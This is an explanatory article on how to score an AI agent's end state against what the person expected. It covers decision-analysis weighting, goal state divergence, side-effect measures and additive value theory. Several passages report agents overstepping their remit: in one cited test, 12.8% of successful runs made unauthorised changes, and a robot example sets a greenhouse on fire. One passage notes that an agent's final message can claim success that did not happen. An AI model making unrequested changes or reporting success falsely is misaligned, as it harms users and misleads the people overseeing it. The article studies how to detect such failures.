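# Deciding which outcome differences matter when scoring an AI agent against human expectations

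## The scoring problem and a worked case

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by acting on an environment, for example by editing files, updating a database, booking a flight or steering a robot. The state of the environment when the agent stops is called the achieved state. In outcome scoring, a scorer compares the achieved state with the state that the person who set the task expected, and expresses the difference as a divergence score, which is lower when the two states are closer.

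The two states usually differ in several ways, and a single score has to put all the differences, from trivial to disastrous, on one scale. Decision analysis, which helps people choose between options when their aims conflict, deals with the same problem in choices about houses, airport sites and public spending. It supplies most of the concepts needed here.

### Stated goals, expected states and achieved states

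An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence of what it did. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking, where the agent's last message may announce success but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, bases its scores on the final state and the event log for the same reason. Salesforce engineers, writing about a test for agents that handle customer accounts, recommend inspecting the billing system after a refund and checking that nothing else changed that should not have.

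That last check needs a standard, which the instruction alone does not provide. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, distinguish what a person says from what the person has in mind. The goal specification is only "a partial state specification", so many end states satisfy it, but the person who gives it expects a particular one. In their example, somebody asks a robot to water plants that stand under heat lamps, and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose instead, the water shatters the hot lamps, and the sparks set the greenhouse on fire. The robot still met the goal specification, because it watered the plants. Sikes (2025), in *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, adds a milder case in which the greenhouse is full of flowers but the pail ends up in an unexpected spot. Both outcomes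 diverge from the expected state, but the fire is clearly worse.

When people state their goals, they leave many out, even on subjects they know well. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school, which they had all recently done. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives and ticked those that mattered to them. The 62 who completed the exercise correctly had written down 7.4 objectives on average but ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written. The students also ranked their ten most important objectives, and on average they had failed to think of four of them, so the tendency to tick generously from a long list cannot fully explain the gap. Choosing a school is very different from instructing software, but a person who types a one-line request has probably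 given it less thought than these students gave to their degree.

So someone has to reconstruct the expected state before scoring can start. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) does this for 205 scenarios, each with requirements that a user would take for granted. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space expects it to keep active projects and files without a backup. Two independent experts reviewed every scenario, partly to remove expectations peculiar to its author, and a scenario was kept only if both approved it. The best of 16 models met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios. This figure does not indicate how often models fail in everyday use, because the set includes only scenarios that at least one leading model had already failed.

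An agent can also do everything the person wanted and still cause a side effect, which is a change the task did not call for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. Most of these runs involved deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting; without those requests, the share drops to 4.1%. The test measures whether a change went beyond the user's permission, not how much harm it did, so commenting on the wrong ticket and cancelling a whole series of meetings each count as a violation.

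### A customer database with duplicates

To illustrate the weighting problem, suppose a shop's database lists many customers more than once, and the owner tells an agent to merge the duplicate records. The goal specification covers only the duplicates. Without saying so, the owner also expects every genuine customer to be in the database afterwards and none to receive a stray email, and would like to get on with the morning's work.

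After a run, the scorer can draw up a state diff, a list of everything that changed between start and finish. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a set of 224 tasks in office software such as Slack and Google Calendar, does this by comparing snapshots of the whole environment from before and after the run. Each line of the diff shows a change in a feature, which is any recorded property of the state, such as whether a record exists, whether its telephone field is blank, or whether a message has left the outbox. AI planning researchers call a true-or-false feature a fluent.

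A database has thousands of features, and its owner cares about very few of them individually. The owner's concerns take the form of attributes, which are measures, perhaps built from many features, with a defined worst and best level. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, a textbook chapter on asking people about their values, gives the example of a house buyer who wants to live near the centre, where the attribute is the city zone in which each house stands. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* gives five properties of a good attribute: it should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. "Damage to the database" would be ambiguous because two people could read it differently, while "genuine records lost" is much harder to misread.

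Four attributes cover what the owner expects. Each attribute's range is the span between its worst and best levels. The agent makes two runs, A and B, from the same starting point.

| Attribute | Best level | Worst level | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates left | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Genuine records lost | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Emails sent to customers by mistake | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Minutes the user waits | 0 | 60 | 15 | 10 |

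The finished database doesn't show waiting time, but a log can record it, and it can then be scored like any other feature. Sikes and colleagues treat safety-relevant events during the process the same way, by adding a fluent that records whether the event happened.

The simplest divergence score counts wrong records, so lower is better. Run A leaves ten duplicates and loses no genuine customers, so it scores 10. Run B leaves no duplicates but loses one genuine customer, so it scores 1 and ranks well ahead of Run A.

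Many owners would prefer A, because a second run can clear up the nuisance of leftover duplicates. A lost record may hold an address and a purchase history that nobody can reconstruct, and the owner may not notice the gap until the customer complains. An owner with a reliable nightly backup might prefer B, because restoring one record is quick. Both preferences are reasonable, but the count gives the same result for both owners.

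### The weights inside a plain count

The count gives one penalty point for every wrong record, so a lost customer counts the same as a leftover duplicate, and stray emails and waiting time don't count at all. An owner should prefer A exactly when losing one genuine record is worse than ten leftover duplicates and five extra minutes of waiting combined. Anyone who scores by the count assumes, on the owner's behalf, that it is not worse.

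Decision analysts break such a judgement into two parts, one of which values each attribute separately. A single-attribute value function assigns a value to each level of an attribute, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best (many practitioners use 0 to 100). The function need not be a straight line. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of an emergency call service, where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The function for lost records could well curve the other way. Losing even one customer's record may mean the owner has to check the entire database, so going from no losses to one would hurt more than going from four to five.

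The other part compares attributes with one another. A swing is the change of one attribute from its worst to its best level while the others stay fixed, and the attribute's weight is the share of total value gained by that swing. Morton likens weights to exchange rates between currencies, and insists that asking how important a criterion is without specifying amounts is meaningless, even though people readily answer. The Government Analysis Function guide gives the example of safety, which stakeholders weight very highly because of its name, even though the best and worst options may be almost equally safe. In the shop, the weight of "genuine records lost" should likewise depend on its range, even though it sounds more important than "duplicates left". If a badly behaved agent could lose 500 customers instead of five, the swing would cover a far greater loss and the weight would have to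 rise, even if the owner cared no more about each customer than before.

With both parts in hand, the usual total is the additive value function:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄

Here each v is the value of the level achieved on one attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, and the weights sum to 1. A divergence score is then 1 − V. Adding the weighted values makes sense only if the owner's preferences meet certain independence conditions across the attributes.

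The plain count is a formula of this kind. A full swing on duplicates is worth 40 points and a full swing on lost records is worth 5, for a total of 45. With straight-line value functions, the count therefore gives duplicates a weight of 40/45, or about 0.89, and lost records a weight of 5/45, or about 0.11. Emails and waiting get zero weight, so an agent that sent 200 customers a baffling message would not be penalized. Under these weights, clearing forty duplicates is worth eight times as much as keeping five genuine customers. Few owners would agree with that, and weights obtained from the owner can reverse the order of A and B.

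*Chapter 6 Weights*, from the methodology of an index of inclusive growth across countries, points out that even "unweighted" indicators carry implicit weights. In software, these weights may come from something as arbitrary as the layout of the database. Suppose the customer lost in run B had thirty past orders on file, and the state diff lists each deleted order on its own line. A scorer who counts lines instead of records now gets 31 for run B. If each leftover duplicate takes up a single line, run A still scores 10, so A now wins even though the owner's wishes and the agent's conduct haven't changed.

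### Evidence about the right weights

A weighted sum is a legitimate score if it represents a person's preferences. Mathematical theory shows that such a sum exists when the preferences have certain properties, and what goes wrong when they don't. But the theory doesn't determine how many duplicates one customer is worth to the shop's owner.

In elicitation, an interviewer asks a person a set series of questions about levels and swings, then works out value functions and weights from the answers. According to the Government Analysis Function guide, people's direct ratings of how strongly they prefer something have limited repeatability, while their rank orders tend to repeat well. Laboratory experiments can measure this kind of instability, for example by asking the same question in two forms, or by changing the range to see whether the weight changes as it should.

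Researchers can also infer weights from people's choices. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), annotators read about a mishap, rated two plans for fixing it and picked the one they preferred. The researchers then used logistic regression, a statistical model of either-or choices, to estimate how much each attribute of a plan counted, and found that an attribute's importance varied by topic. This approach spares people the unfamiliar task of putting numbers on their feelings. However, as Morton illustrates with a choice of drinks, an onlooker can see which one a thirsty person takes but not how strongly the person preferred it. The estimates also depend on which pairs of plans people saw.

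Scoring rules already in use are a different kind of evidence, because their formulas contain weights whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's partial-credit score is the fraction of criteria that the agent met, so every criterion in a scenario counts equally. Their main score gives credit only when the agent meets all of them. If a rule like that required perfection on duplicates and lost records, runs A and B would both fail, and the owner would not learn which to prefer. Anthropic describes weighted totals, all-or-nothing rules and hybrids as options for each task. Inspecting such rules shows what evaluators do, but not whether the people who set the tasks would agree.

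Finally, calculation can show when the weights make no difference. In Morton's example, two houses match on price, location and size, but one lacks the other's character, so a buyer who values character can reject it without using weights. Similarly, a third run of the agent that left ten duplicates, lost one customer and took 15 minutes would lose to both A and B under any positive weights. Choosing between A and B does require weights, because A did better on lost records and B did better on duplicates and waiting time. The owner can calculate how far those weights would have to change before the other run won.

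## Formal measures of the gap between achieved and expected states

The count of wrong records in the shop is an informal version of a measure that AI planning researchers have defined exactly. In classical planning, a program works out a sequence of actions in a world whose rules it knows. A state is the set of fluents, or facts that can change, that are true at a given point. To compare two states, a scorer lists the fluents that are true in only one of them.

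### Goal state divergence

Sikes and colleagues call this list the state divergence, and define it as the symmetric difference of the two states. If E is the expected state and A the achieved state, then:

E Δ A = the fluents true in E but not in A, together with the fluents true in A but not in E

Goal state divergence applies the definition to two final states, the one the robot's plan actually reaches and the one the person's expected plan would reach. The second depends on the person's model of the robot, which consists of their beliefs about the starting conditions and what the robot can do. In the greenhouse, the person doesn't know that the robot can use a hose, so no plan in their model involves one. The definition assumes that the robot's model and the person's model have the same fluents and goal specification. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan published the measure at the AAAI conference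 in 2026, two years after the preprint.

The number of fluents in the set can serve as a divergence score. Suppose three fluents describe the greenhouse:

| Final state | Plants watered | Pail on its shelf | Greenhouse on fire | Fluents that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | true | true | false | – |
| Robot uses the pail and leaves it on the floor | true | false | false | 1 |
| Robot uses the hose and the lamps shatter | true | true | true | 1 |

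The robot that burns down the greenhouse gets the same score as the one that forgets to put the pail away. A more detailed description would give them different scores, but wouldn't reliably score the worse outcome higher. With extra fluents for broken lamps and dead plants, the fire would score 3. If another fluent for each flowerpot recorded whether it was in its usual place, a robot that nudged thirty pots aside would score 30. Sikes's thesis uses the misplaced pail to illustrate the smallest possible divergence and the fire to illustrate the largest, but the definition doesn't guarantee that order.

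### Bounds when the expected plan is unknown

Several plans usually satisfy a goal, and the person may have had any of them in mind. Sikes and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the number of differing fluents. They consider every pairing of a plan that works in the person's model with one that works in the robot's. The upper bound is the largest number of differing fluents in any pairing, and the lower bound is the smallest.

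Suppose the person might expect the pail to be on the shelf or on the floor, and the robot might leave it in either place or use the hose. If the person expects the pail on the floor and the robot uses the hose, the pail and the fire both differ, so the upper bound is 2. If both plans put the pail on the shelf, nothing differs, so the lower bound is 0.

In larger problems, a planner does the search. This is a program that looks for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The researchers give it a single combined problem with two copies of every fluent, one for the person's model and one for the robot's:

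1. The planner completes a plan in the person's model.
2. It completes a plan in the robot's model.
3. It compares the two copies of each fluent, one fluent at a time. Each comparison is an action with a price, which depends on whether the copies agree.

For the upper bound, disagreement has zero cost and agreement has a very high cost, so the minimum-cost solution is a pair of plans whose end states differ as much as possible. For the lower bound, these costs are swapped. In both cases, the bound is the number of disagreements in the minimum-cost solution. Ordinary actions cost 1 each, so the high cost must exceed the total cost of the longest plan worth considering. Otherwise, a solution with the wrong number of disagreements could have the lowest total cost because it takes fewer steps. The paper sets the high cost above 2 to the power of the number of fluents in both copies, which is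 2⁶, or 64, for the three-fluent greenhouse.

The thesis correctly describes the gap between the upper and lower bounds on goal state divergence as a kind of confidence interval, where a smaller gap means a more certain estimate. But it also uses the gap to approximate the divergence itself, which is a mistake. In the greenhouse example, the gap is 2 whether the robot does exactly what the person expected (a divergence of 0) or burns the greenhouse down. If both bounds were 5, the gap would be 0, even though five fluents would certainly differ.

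The bounds can also be very loose because they cover every valid plan, however odd, such as the thesis's example of a robot that turns ten circles before watering the flowers. Moving the hose to a far corner leaves the upper bound unchanged because the robot could still fetch it. To change the bound, the designer has to remove the hose or lock it away. An appendix suggests considering only plans that the person is reasonably likely to think of, assuming that people more often expect plans that take less effort.

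Removing the hose is an example of environment design, which means changing the surroundings in advance so that the robot's final state matches expectations. The main experiments tested a program that searches for the smallest set of changes that would bring both bounds to zero. The researchers made 125 instances from problems in five standard planning domains, including stacking blocks, running lifts and delivering packages. In each instance, the original problem served as the robot's model, and the person's model was a copy with five random fluents deleted from the starting state. The program's average time ranged from about 4 to 118 seconds per problem, compared with 18 to 454 seconds for a method that tried one set of changes after another.

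The thesis reports perfect alignment in all five domains, but a perfect match was always possible because the researchers had rewritten the goals so that every plan ended in the same state, and had made sure that five changes would always be enough. In a smaller test on lift problems without this guarantee, both bounds fell as the program was allowed more changes, and they reached zero in one problem. None of these experiments involved people judging outcomes, so they cannot show whether a person would consider a state with two differing fluents closer to expectations than one with four.

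### Adding weights to the differences

Sikes acknowledges in the thesis that it treats all fluents the same, although some contribute more than others to a dangerous outcome. Sikes leaves separating benign side effects from hazardous ones to future work. The weighted version below extends the published definitions and does not come from any of these works.

Give each fluent f a weight w(f) of zero or more, and add up the weights of the fluents that differ:

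D(E, A) = the sum of w(f) over every fluent f in E Δ A

If every weight is 1, D is the number of fluents that differ. If the fire has a weight of 1,000 and the pail and each flowerpot have a weight of 1, the misplaced pail scores 1, the thirty nudged pots score 30 and the fire scores 1,000. A fluent has only two levels, so flipping it covers its whole range. Dividing D by the sum of all the weights therefore gives 1 − V, where V is the additive value function that assigns 1 to each fluent that matches and 0 to each that doesn't.

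The planner can compute weighted bounds if the penalty for each fluent f is scaled by its weight w(f). For the lower bound, disagreement on f adds a penalty of K × w(f), where K is a large constant, and agreement adds no penalty. For the upper bound, the penalty applies to agreement instead. Minimizing agreement gives the upper bound because the weights of the agreeing and disagreeing fluents always add up to the same total, so the pair of plans with the least agreement by weight also has the most disagreement by weight. If the weights are whole numbers, two different totals differ by at least 1, so any K above the original threshold is large enough.

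The formula works equally well if the pail has a weight of 1,000 and the fire a weight of 1. Neither the definition nor a proof that a planner computes it correctly can show which weights match a person's concerns. Adding the weights is also justified only under the independence conditions that any additive value function needs.

Even with good information about what the person cares about, weights on individual fluents can give the wrong penalty when one event flips several fluents. In the block-stacking domain, placing one block on another changes five fluents: the upper block is now on the lower one, the upper block's top is clear, the lower block's top is no longer clear, the robot's hand is empty, and the robot is no longer holding anything. If the robot stops just before this move, the final state differs from the expected one on all five fluents because of a single omission. If the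 omission deserves a penalty of 10, giving each fluent a weight of 2 produces the right total, but only when all five differ. If the robot puts the block on the table instead, its hand is empty as expected, so the penalty falls even though the stack is just as incomplete.

It is usually safer to assign all the weight to the fluent that the person cares about and none to its automatic consequences. In the shop, "this customer's record exists" would have a weight, and the thirty order lines that are deleted with the record would have a weight of zero. If the owner also needs the orders for the tax return, they should have their own weight.

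The symmetric difference also does not separate changes the agent failed to make from changes nobody asked for. Suppose the agent leaves one duplicate in place and creates a junk record. Both records exist in the achieved state but not in the expected one, so the symmetric difference counts them the same way, though the owner may mind one more than the other. Comparing both states with the starting state separates the two cases. A fluent has only two values, so when its expected and achieved values differ, exactly one of them equals its starting value. If it is the achieved value, the agent left out an intended change. If it is the expected value, the agent made a change nobody asked for.

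When the expected state is fixed, each fluent can go wrong in only one of these ways, so one weight per fluent is enough. Weights meant for many tasks need two entries per fluent, because a record that must be kept in one task may have to be removed in another. The planner can support this because it already has separate comparison actions for "true for the robot, false for the person" and the reverse, and each can have its own weight. However, the method mislabels some differences if the person was wrong about the starting state. If the pail was on the shelf throughout, but the person thought it was on the floor and expected it to stay there, the rule would record a missing change even though the person never intended anyone to move it.

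### Side effects and the choice of baseline

Earlier research on side effects mostly did not use an expected state. Penalizing an agent for side effects requires a baseline state to compare the outcome with, and the easiest one to obtain is the starting state.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) use that baseline in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, counting a fluent as a side effect if the plan changed it from its starting value and the goal did not require the change. Earlier work that they cite, including Krakovna and colleagues on relative reachability (2019) and Turner and colleagues on attainable utility preservation (2020), studied side effects in Markov decision processes, models where actions can have uncertain results and earn rewards. Klassen and colleagues brought the problem into classical planning, where they say it had received little attention.

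The choice of baseline affects which changes count against the agent. Suppose the agent copies a missing telephone number from a duplicate record into the one it keeps. The owner expects this but never mentioned it, so it counts as a side effect when measured from the starting state but not from the expected state. A scorer can save a snapshot of the starting state but has to reconstruct the expected state. A third possible baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. In classical planning this is the same as the starting state, because only the agent changes the world. In an open shop, however, a new order may arrive during the run, and comparing with the starting state would wrongly blame the agent for it.

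Klassen and colleagues also propose a measure based on what other agents can still do after a plan runs. A goal side effect occurs when the plan leaves another agent unable to reach a goal it could have reached before. Their planner minimizes a weighted sum of the goals it blocks. The weights can reflect how likely the other agent is to pursue each goal or how important it is to keep the goal reachable. A policy side effect occurs when another agent can no longer reach its goal in its usual way, even if another way remains. In the shop, a saved search might no longer work after the merge, even though the owner could still find every customer by hand.

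Their experiments compare these measures. In one problem, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, which blocks a beaver and a raccoon from places they might want to reach. An ordinary plan changed 17 fluents as side effects and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. A plan that minimized the number of changed fluents reduced the count to 13 but still blocked all three goals. A plan that minimized blocked goals cleaned selected squares and blocked only one goal.

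In five of the 12 problems, the ordinary plan blocked at least one goal. Minimizing the number of changed fluents prevented this in four of the five, three of which were variants of the same storage problem. In a floor-tiling problem, it cut the side effects from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Making fewer changes therefore often helps other agents, but the number of changes is not a dependable measure of harm. The results are not evidence about human judgements, because the researchers chose which goals mattered.

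### Limits in place of a distance

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and its occupancy frequency for a state is roughly the share of time the agent spends there when following the policy, with later steps counting for less. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equals" or "is greater than", and a number from 0 to 1. In the greenhouse, "there must never be a fire" means that the frequency of states with a fire equals 0, and "the plants must get watered" means that the frequency of states with watered plants is greater than 0.

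The pail needs no limit unless the person cares where it ends up, so the fire and the misplaced pail no longer get the same score. The limits also apply to the whole run, so a fire that the robot put out before stopping would still count.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use this framework to explain why stated rewards can fail. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person has mixed them up. Any reward that seems right to the person favours the switch they believe is safe, so the agent presses the wrong one. A reward that led the agent to the safe state would look wrong to the person. This proves that sometimes no single reward function can produce the expected result in both the person's model and the real world, even though the expectation itself, "end up in the safe state", applies in both.

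A policy either satisfies each limit or violates it, so limits can separate forbidden, required and unimportant states, but they cannot show which of two violations is worse. The researchers also evaluate a rival method based on inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as a clue to what the person wants. They again count the violated expectations, weighting each equally, and report averages between 0.9 and 6 depending on the problem.

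### Asking which features matter

A person may expect many things about the final state without caring about all of them. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives the example of someone who asks a robot for tea and suggests a plan: fetch a ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves and brew them. The robot cannot climb ladders. The person expects the final state to include good tea and a ladder next to the cupboard. The paper therefore treats the true goal as an unknown part of the expected state, and assumes that the true goal includes at least the stated goal. In terms of weights, tea quality has a positive weight and the ladder's position has a weight of zero, whereas goal state divergence would count both.

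The researchers argue that asking the person whether they want anything else would fail, because people don't think of requirements that seem too obvious to mention, such as that the tea must contain water. The robot therefore has to ask about particular features, and it needs a way to choose them.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed a querying method in 2018. According to Sikes's summary, their robot needs explicit permission to change any feature, and it asks the person about selected features whose status is unknown.

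Mechergui and Sreedharan's 2024 method narrows the list by working backwards from the reward that the person chose. It assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person expects the robot to follow an optimal policy, one that earns the highest possible reward. If some optimal policy in the person's model visits a state, the person cannot have meant to forbid that state, or they would have chosen a different reward. Likewise, the person cannot have required a state that some optimal policy skips. The remaining states might be forbidden or required. The robot then looks for a policy in the real world that satisfies all these possible limits, and asks only about those it would have to break.

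The researchers tested this on five kinds of grid world, with grids of up to 12 by 12 squares. The method needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the problem, and problems in the slowest group took less than four minutes each on average. The method of Zhang, Durfee and Singh solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, because the number of policies it had to compute grew exponentially. However, the researchers had marked every feature as unknown, which maximized the work that method had to do. The answers came from a stored list of the correct limits, so the experiment measured how many questions the method asks, not whether people can answer them.

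People may also leave out a requirement because they think it is inevitable. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist also wants to see the city centre but doesn't say so, because every route they know goes through it. The agent knows about the metro, which bypasses it. The researchers call a state a bottleneck if every route must pass through it, and they treat the bottlenecks in the person's possible models as candidates for unstated goals. The agent tries to reach them all, and asks the person about a candidate when it can't. Tulli and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, which they consider reasonable in simple cases.

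All these methods use yes-or-no questions. An answer can show that a feature's weight is not zero, but not how large it should be. The shop's owner would say yes to both "should I avoid losing customers?" and "should I avoid leaving duplicates?", and those answers would not help choose between runs A and B.

### Graded similarity between states

A fluent such as "pail on its shelf" ignores distance, so a pail one metre away can count the same as a pail in the next town. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, use a graded comparison. Their system, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn a text description of the world into a list of objects, each with properties such as location or temperature. It does the same for the goal, and then scores how similar the two descriptions are in meaning:

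1. For each object in the goal, find the best match in the current state.
2. Average the similarity of the object's properties, and multiply by how well the object's identity matches.
3. Average the results over all the objects in the goal.

The score rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, so 1 minus the score behaves like a divergence score. The two averages implicitly weight the properties. Suppose a goal lists the plants with one property (watered) and the pail with four (on the shelf, upright, clean and empty). Each object contributes half the score, so if the identities match perfectly, watering the plants has a weight of 1/2 and each property of the pail 1/8. If the language model had listed only two properties for the pail, each would have had a weight of 1/4, even though the person's wishes were the same.

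StateFactory was tested on 2,454 action sequences from five text environments, covering tasks such as household chores, science experiments and online shopping. Error was measured as a distance based on the correlation between predicted and true progress, where lower is better. StateFactory scored 0.297, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82. The best language model asked to judge progress directly scored 0.322, and a model trained on examples from all five environments scored 0.282.

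Breaking the state into smaller parts reduced the error from 0.57 with raw text to 0.43 with a text summary of the state, 0.35 with separate objects and 0.30 with separate properties. According to the paper, an important change can get lost among the other words in a long text. In effect, the wording of the description determined how much weight each change received.

The researchers calculated the "true" progress in this test rather than asking people to judge it. In a successful demonstration by an expert, it was the share of steps completed, and sequences of random actions got zero. The test therefore shows that the score tracks progress along a demonstration, which is useful for guiding an agent. With StateFactory's help, one agent's success rate on household tasks rose from 34% to 56%. The test doesn't measure how well the score ranks bad outcomes. Only objects in the goal enter the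 score, so if the goal lists just the watered plants and the pail, a fire in the greenhouse lowers the score only if it changes one of their listed properties.

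## When a weighted sum of differences is justified

The plain count, the weighted distance between fluents, and StateFactory's averages all add up separate differences, so each difference changes the total by a fixed amount, regardless of what else went wrong in the run. Only some people's preferences fit this pattern, and a theorem from the 1960s gives the exact conditions under which they do.

### The additive representation theorem

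A value function represents a person's preferences if it gives one state a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. For a weighted sum to do this, the preferences need some structure. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, set out the conditions for cases where at least three attributes matter to the person:

1. The person can compare any two states, and the comparisons are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
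2. The attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Whichever group of attributes one picks, preferences over their levels stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others.
3. Restricted solvability holds. If one level of an attribute would make a state better than some target and another level would make it worse, a level in between makes the two equally good.
4. The Archimedean condition holds, which rules out infinitely large differences. Enough steps of equal value, however small, eventually cover any gap.

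Given solvability, an additive value function exists if and only if the other three conditions hold. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero points and a common unit, so once each attribute's curve runs from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to 1, only one set of curves and weights fits the preferences. A shop owner whose preferences meet the conditions therefore has definite weights, even if nobody has worked them out.

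Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) proved a version of this result for preferences that vary continuously. Luce and Tukey published an algebraic version in 1964, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) argues that the algebraic route is preferable. Most decision analysts know the theorem from Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

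The result was surprising because measurement seemed to require a physical process of addition, such as laying rods end to end, and preferences have no such process. In a 1920 passage quoted in *Fundamental Measurement*, Campbell wrote that this process is what distinguishes perfectly measurable properties, such as length, from all others. The algebraic proof doesn't need physical addition because it uses one attribute to measure another.

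Suppose a run leaves 40 duplicates and takes no time. The interviewer asks the shop's owner how few duplicates a ten-minute run would have to leave to be just as good, and the owner says 28. Going from 40 duplicates to 28 is then worth ten minutes to the owner. The interviewer asks the same question about a run that leaves 28 duplicates and takes no time, and the owner says 14. For one that leaves 14, the owner says 0. Each step is worth the same ten minutes, so 40, 28, 14 and 0 duplicates get values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This method works only if saving ten minutes is worth as much with 14 duplicates left as with 40, which independence guarantees.

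With only two attributes, independence is a much weaker requirement. It means little more than that fewer duplicates are always better, and so is less waiting. The theorem then also needs the Thomsen condition. On the grid of equal steps just described, this condition requires that improving duplicates by two steps and waiting by one be exactly as good as improving duplicates by one step and waiting by two. With a third attribute, the extra condition is unnecessary because independence then requires the trade-off between any two attributes to stay the same whatever the value of the third.

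Software outcomes raise a further difficulty because a record either exists or doesn't, so there may be no intermediate level that makes two states equally good. Bouyssou and Pirlot show that in such cases independence is not enough to guarantee that values add. In their example, one attribute has levels a, b and c, the other has levels d, e and f, and a person ranks the nine combinations, from best to worst, as ad, bd, ae, af, be, cd, ce, bf, cf. The ranking is independent because a always beats b and b always beats c, whatever the other level, and likewise for d, e and f. But the person prefers ce to bf and bd to ae. If values add, these two preferences together imply that cd is better than af, since b and e cancel, yet the person ranks af above cd.

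For a finite set of outcomes, a computer can check whether a sum fits the owner's stated preferences. Each preference becomes an inequality between unknown values, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, either finds values that satisfy every inequality or shows that none exist. An evaluator with twenty comparisons from the owner could run this check before choosing any weights.

### Ranking runs, measuring gaps and averaging

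Ranking runs requires less information than saying how much better one run was than another, or averaging over many runs. Each of these requires the owner's preferences to meet a different condition.

| Use of the score | Condition for a weighted sum | Question for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Rank single runs | Mutual preferential independence | Does your trade-off between two attributes depend on the others? |
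| Report the size of the gap between runs | Difference independence as well | Is an improvement in one attribute worth more at some levels of the others? |
| Average over runs to compare agents | Additive independence | Do you care whether two problems strike in the same run or in different runs? |

Any formula that orders the runs correctly is good enough for ranking. Squaring every value of V (which lies between 0 and 1) keeps the order but changes the gaps, so the size of a difference, such as 0.2, has no meaning if the score represents only order.

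In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) explain why this matters even to someone who only wants a ranking. The article grew out of an argument over a US Air Force study that rated 43 system concepts on 134 attributes. Smith thought preferential independence was enough to justify the study's weighted sum. Dyer replied that preferential independence was enough to ensure that a sum exists, but that the usual way of finding the value functions assumes more.

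Their example is a person who values a life at its quality times the square root of its length, times a factor for consumption. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1 and length goes up to 50 years. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that ranks lives in the same order. If an interviewer asks which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, because for any given length of life the value rises in a straight line with quality. In that sum, however, the midpoint is about 0.447. An interviewer who builds a weighted sum from answers like 0.6 may therefore rank lives wrongly, even though the person answered sensibly and a correct sum exists.

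To arrive at 0.447, the person would have to find the quality level at which going from 0.2 to that level is worth the same number of years as going from there to 1. In this case, each step is worth giving up 40 of the 50 years. Smith and Dyer know of only one application of this technique, and suspect that even there the subjects ignored the trade-off. (The logarithm also fails at zero years. Morton uses that case to argue against adding length and quality: extending a life by no time at all is worthless, however good the health.)

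The simple question is safe to ask when difference independence holds. An attribute is difference independent of the others if a given improvement in it is worth the same whatever their levels. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) developed the theory. In Smith and Dyer's summary, a weighted sum represents both the ranking of outcomes and the gaps between them if three conditions hold: the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, at least one attribute is difference independent of the others, and judgements of gaps agree with the ranking. In the life example, difference independence fails because better health is worth more to someone with longer to live.

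Some economists doubt that judgements about gaps mean anything, because no choice reveals them. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if he were asked to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. Smith responds by expressing improvements in money, which choices can reveal. For example, a doctor with two definite job offers might accept 20,000 dollars less to work in Los Angeles instead of Ann Arbor. But Dyer points out that adding up such prices still requires difference independence, because it assumes that the prices don't depend on the doctor's salary. In the shop, an evaluator could express differences between runs in minutes of waiting. The owner could then disagree with a report that run A was "twenty minutes better" than run B, provided that the sixtieth minute is about as annoying as the first.

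An owner who picks an agent accepts a gamble over its possible outcomes. The average score ranks such gambles correctly only if the scores are utilities, which are numbers derived from choices between gambles. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* documents behavioural differences between utilities and values derived from strength of preference. Someone may consider the improvement from outcome A to B as large as the improvement from B to C, and still prefer a certain B to an even chance of A or C.

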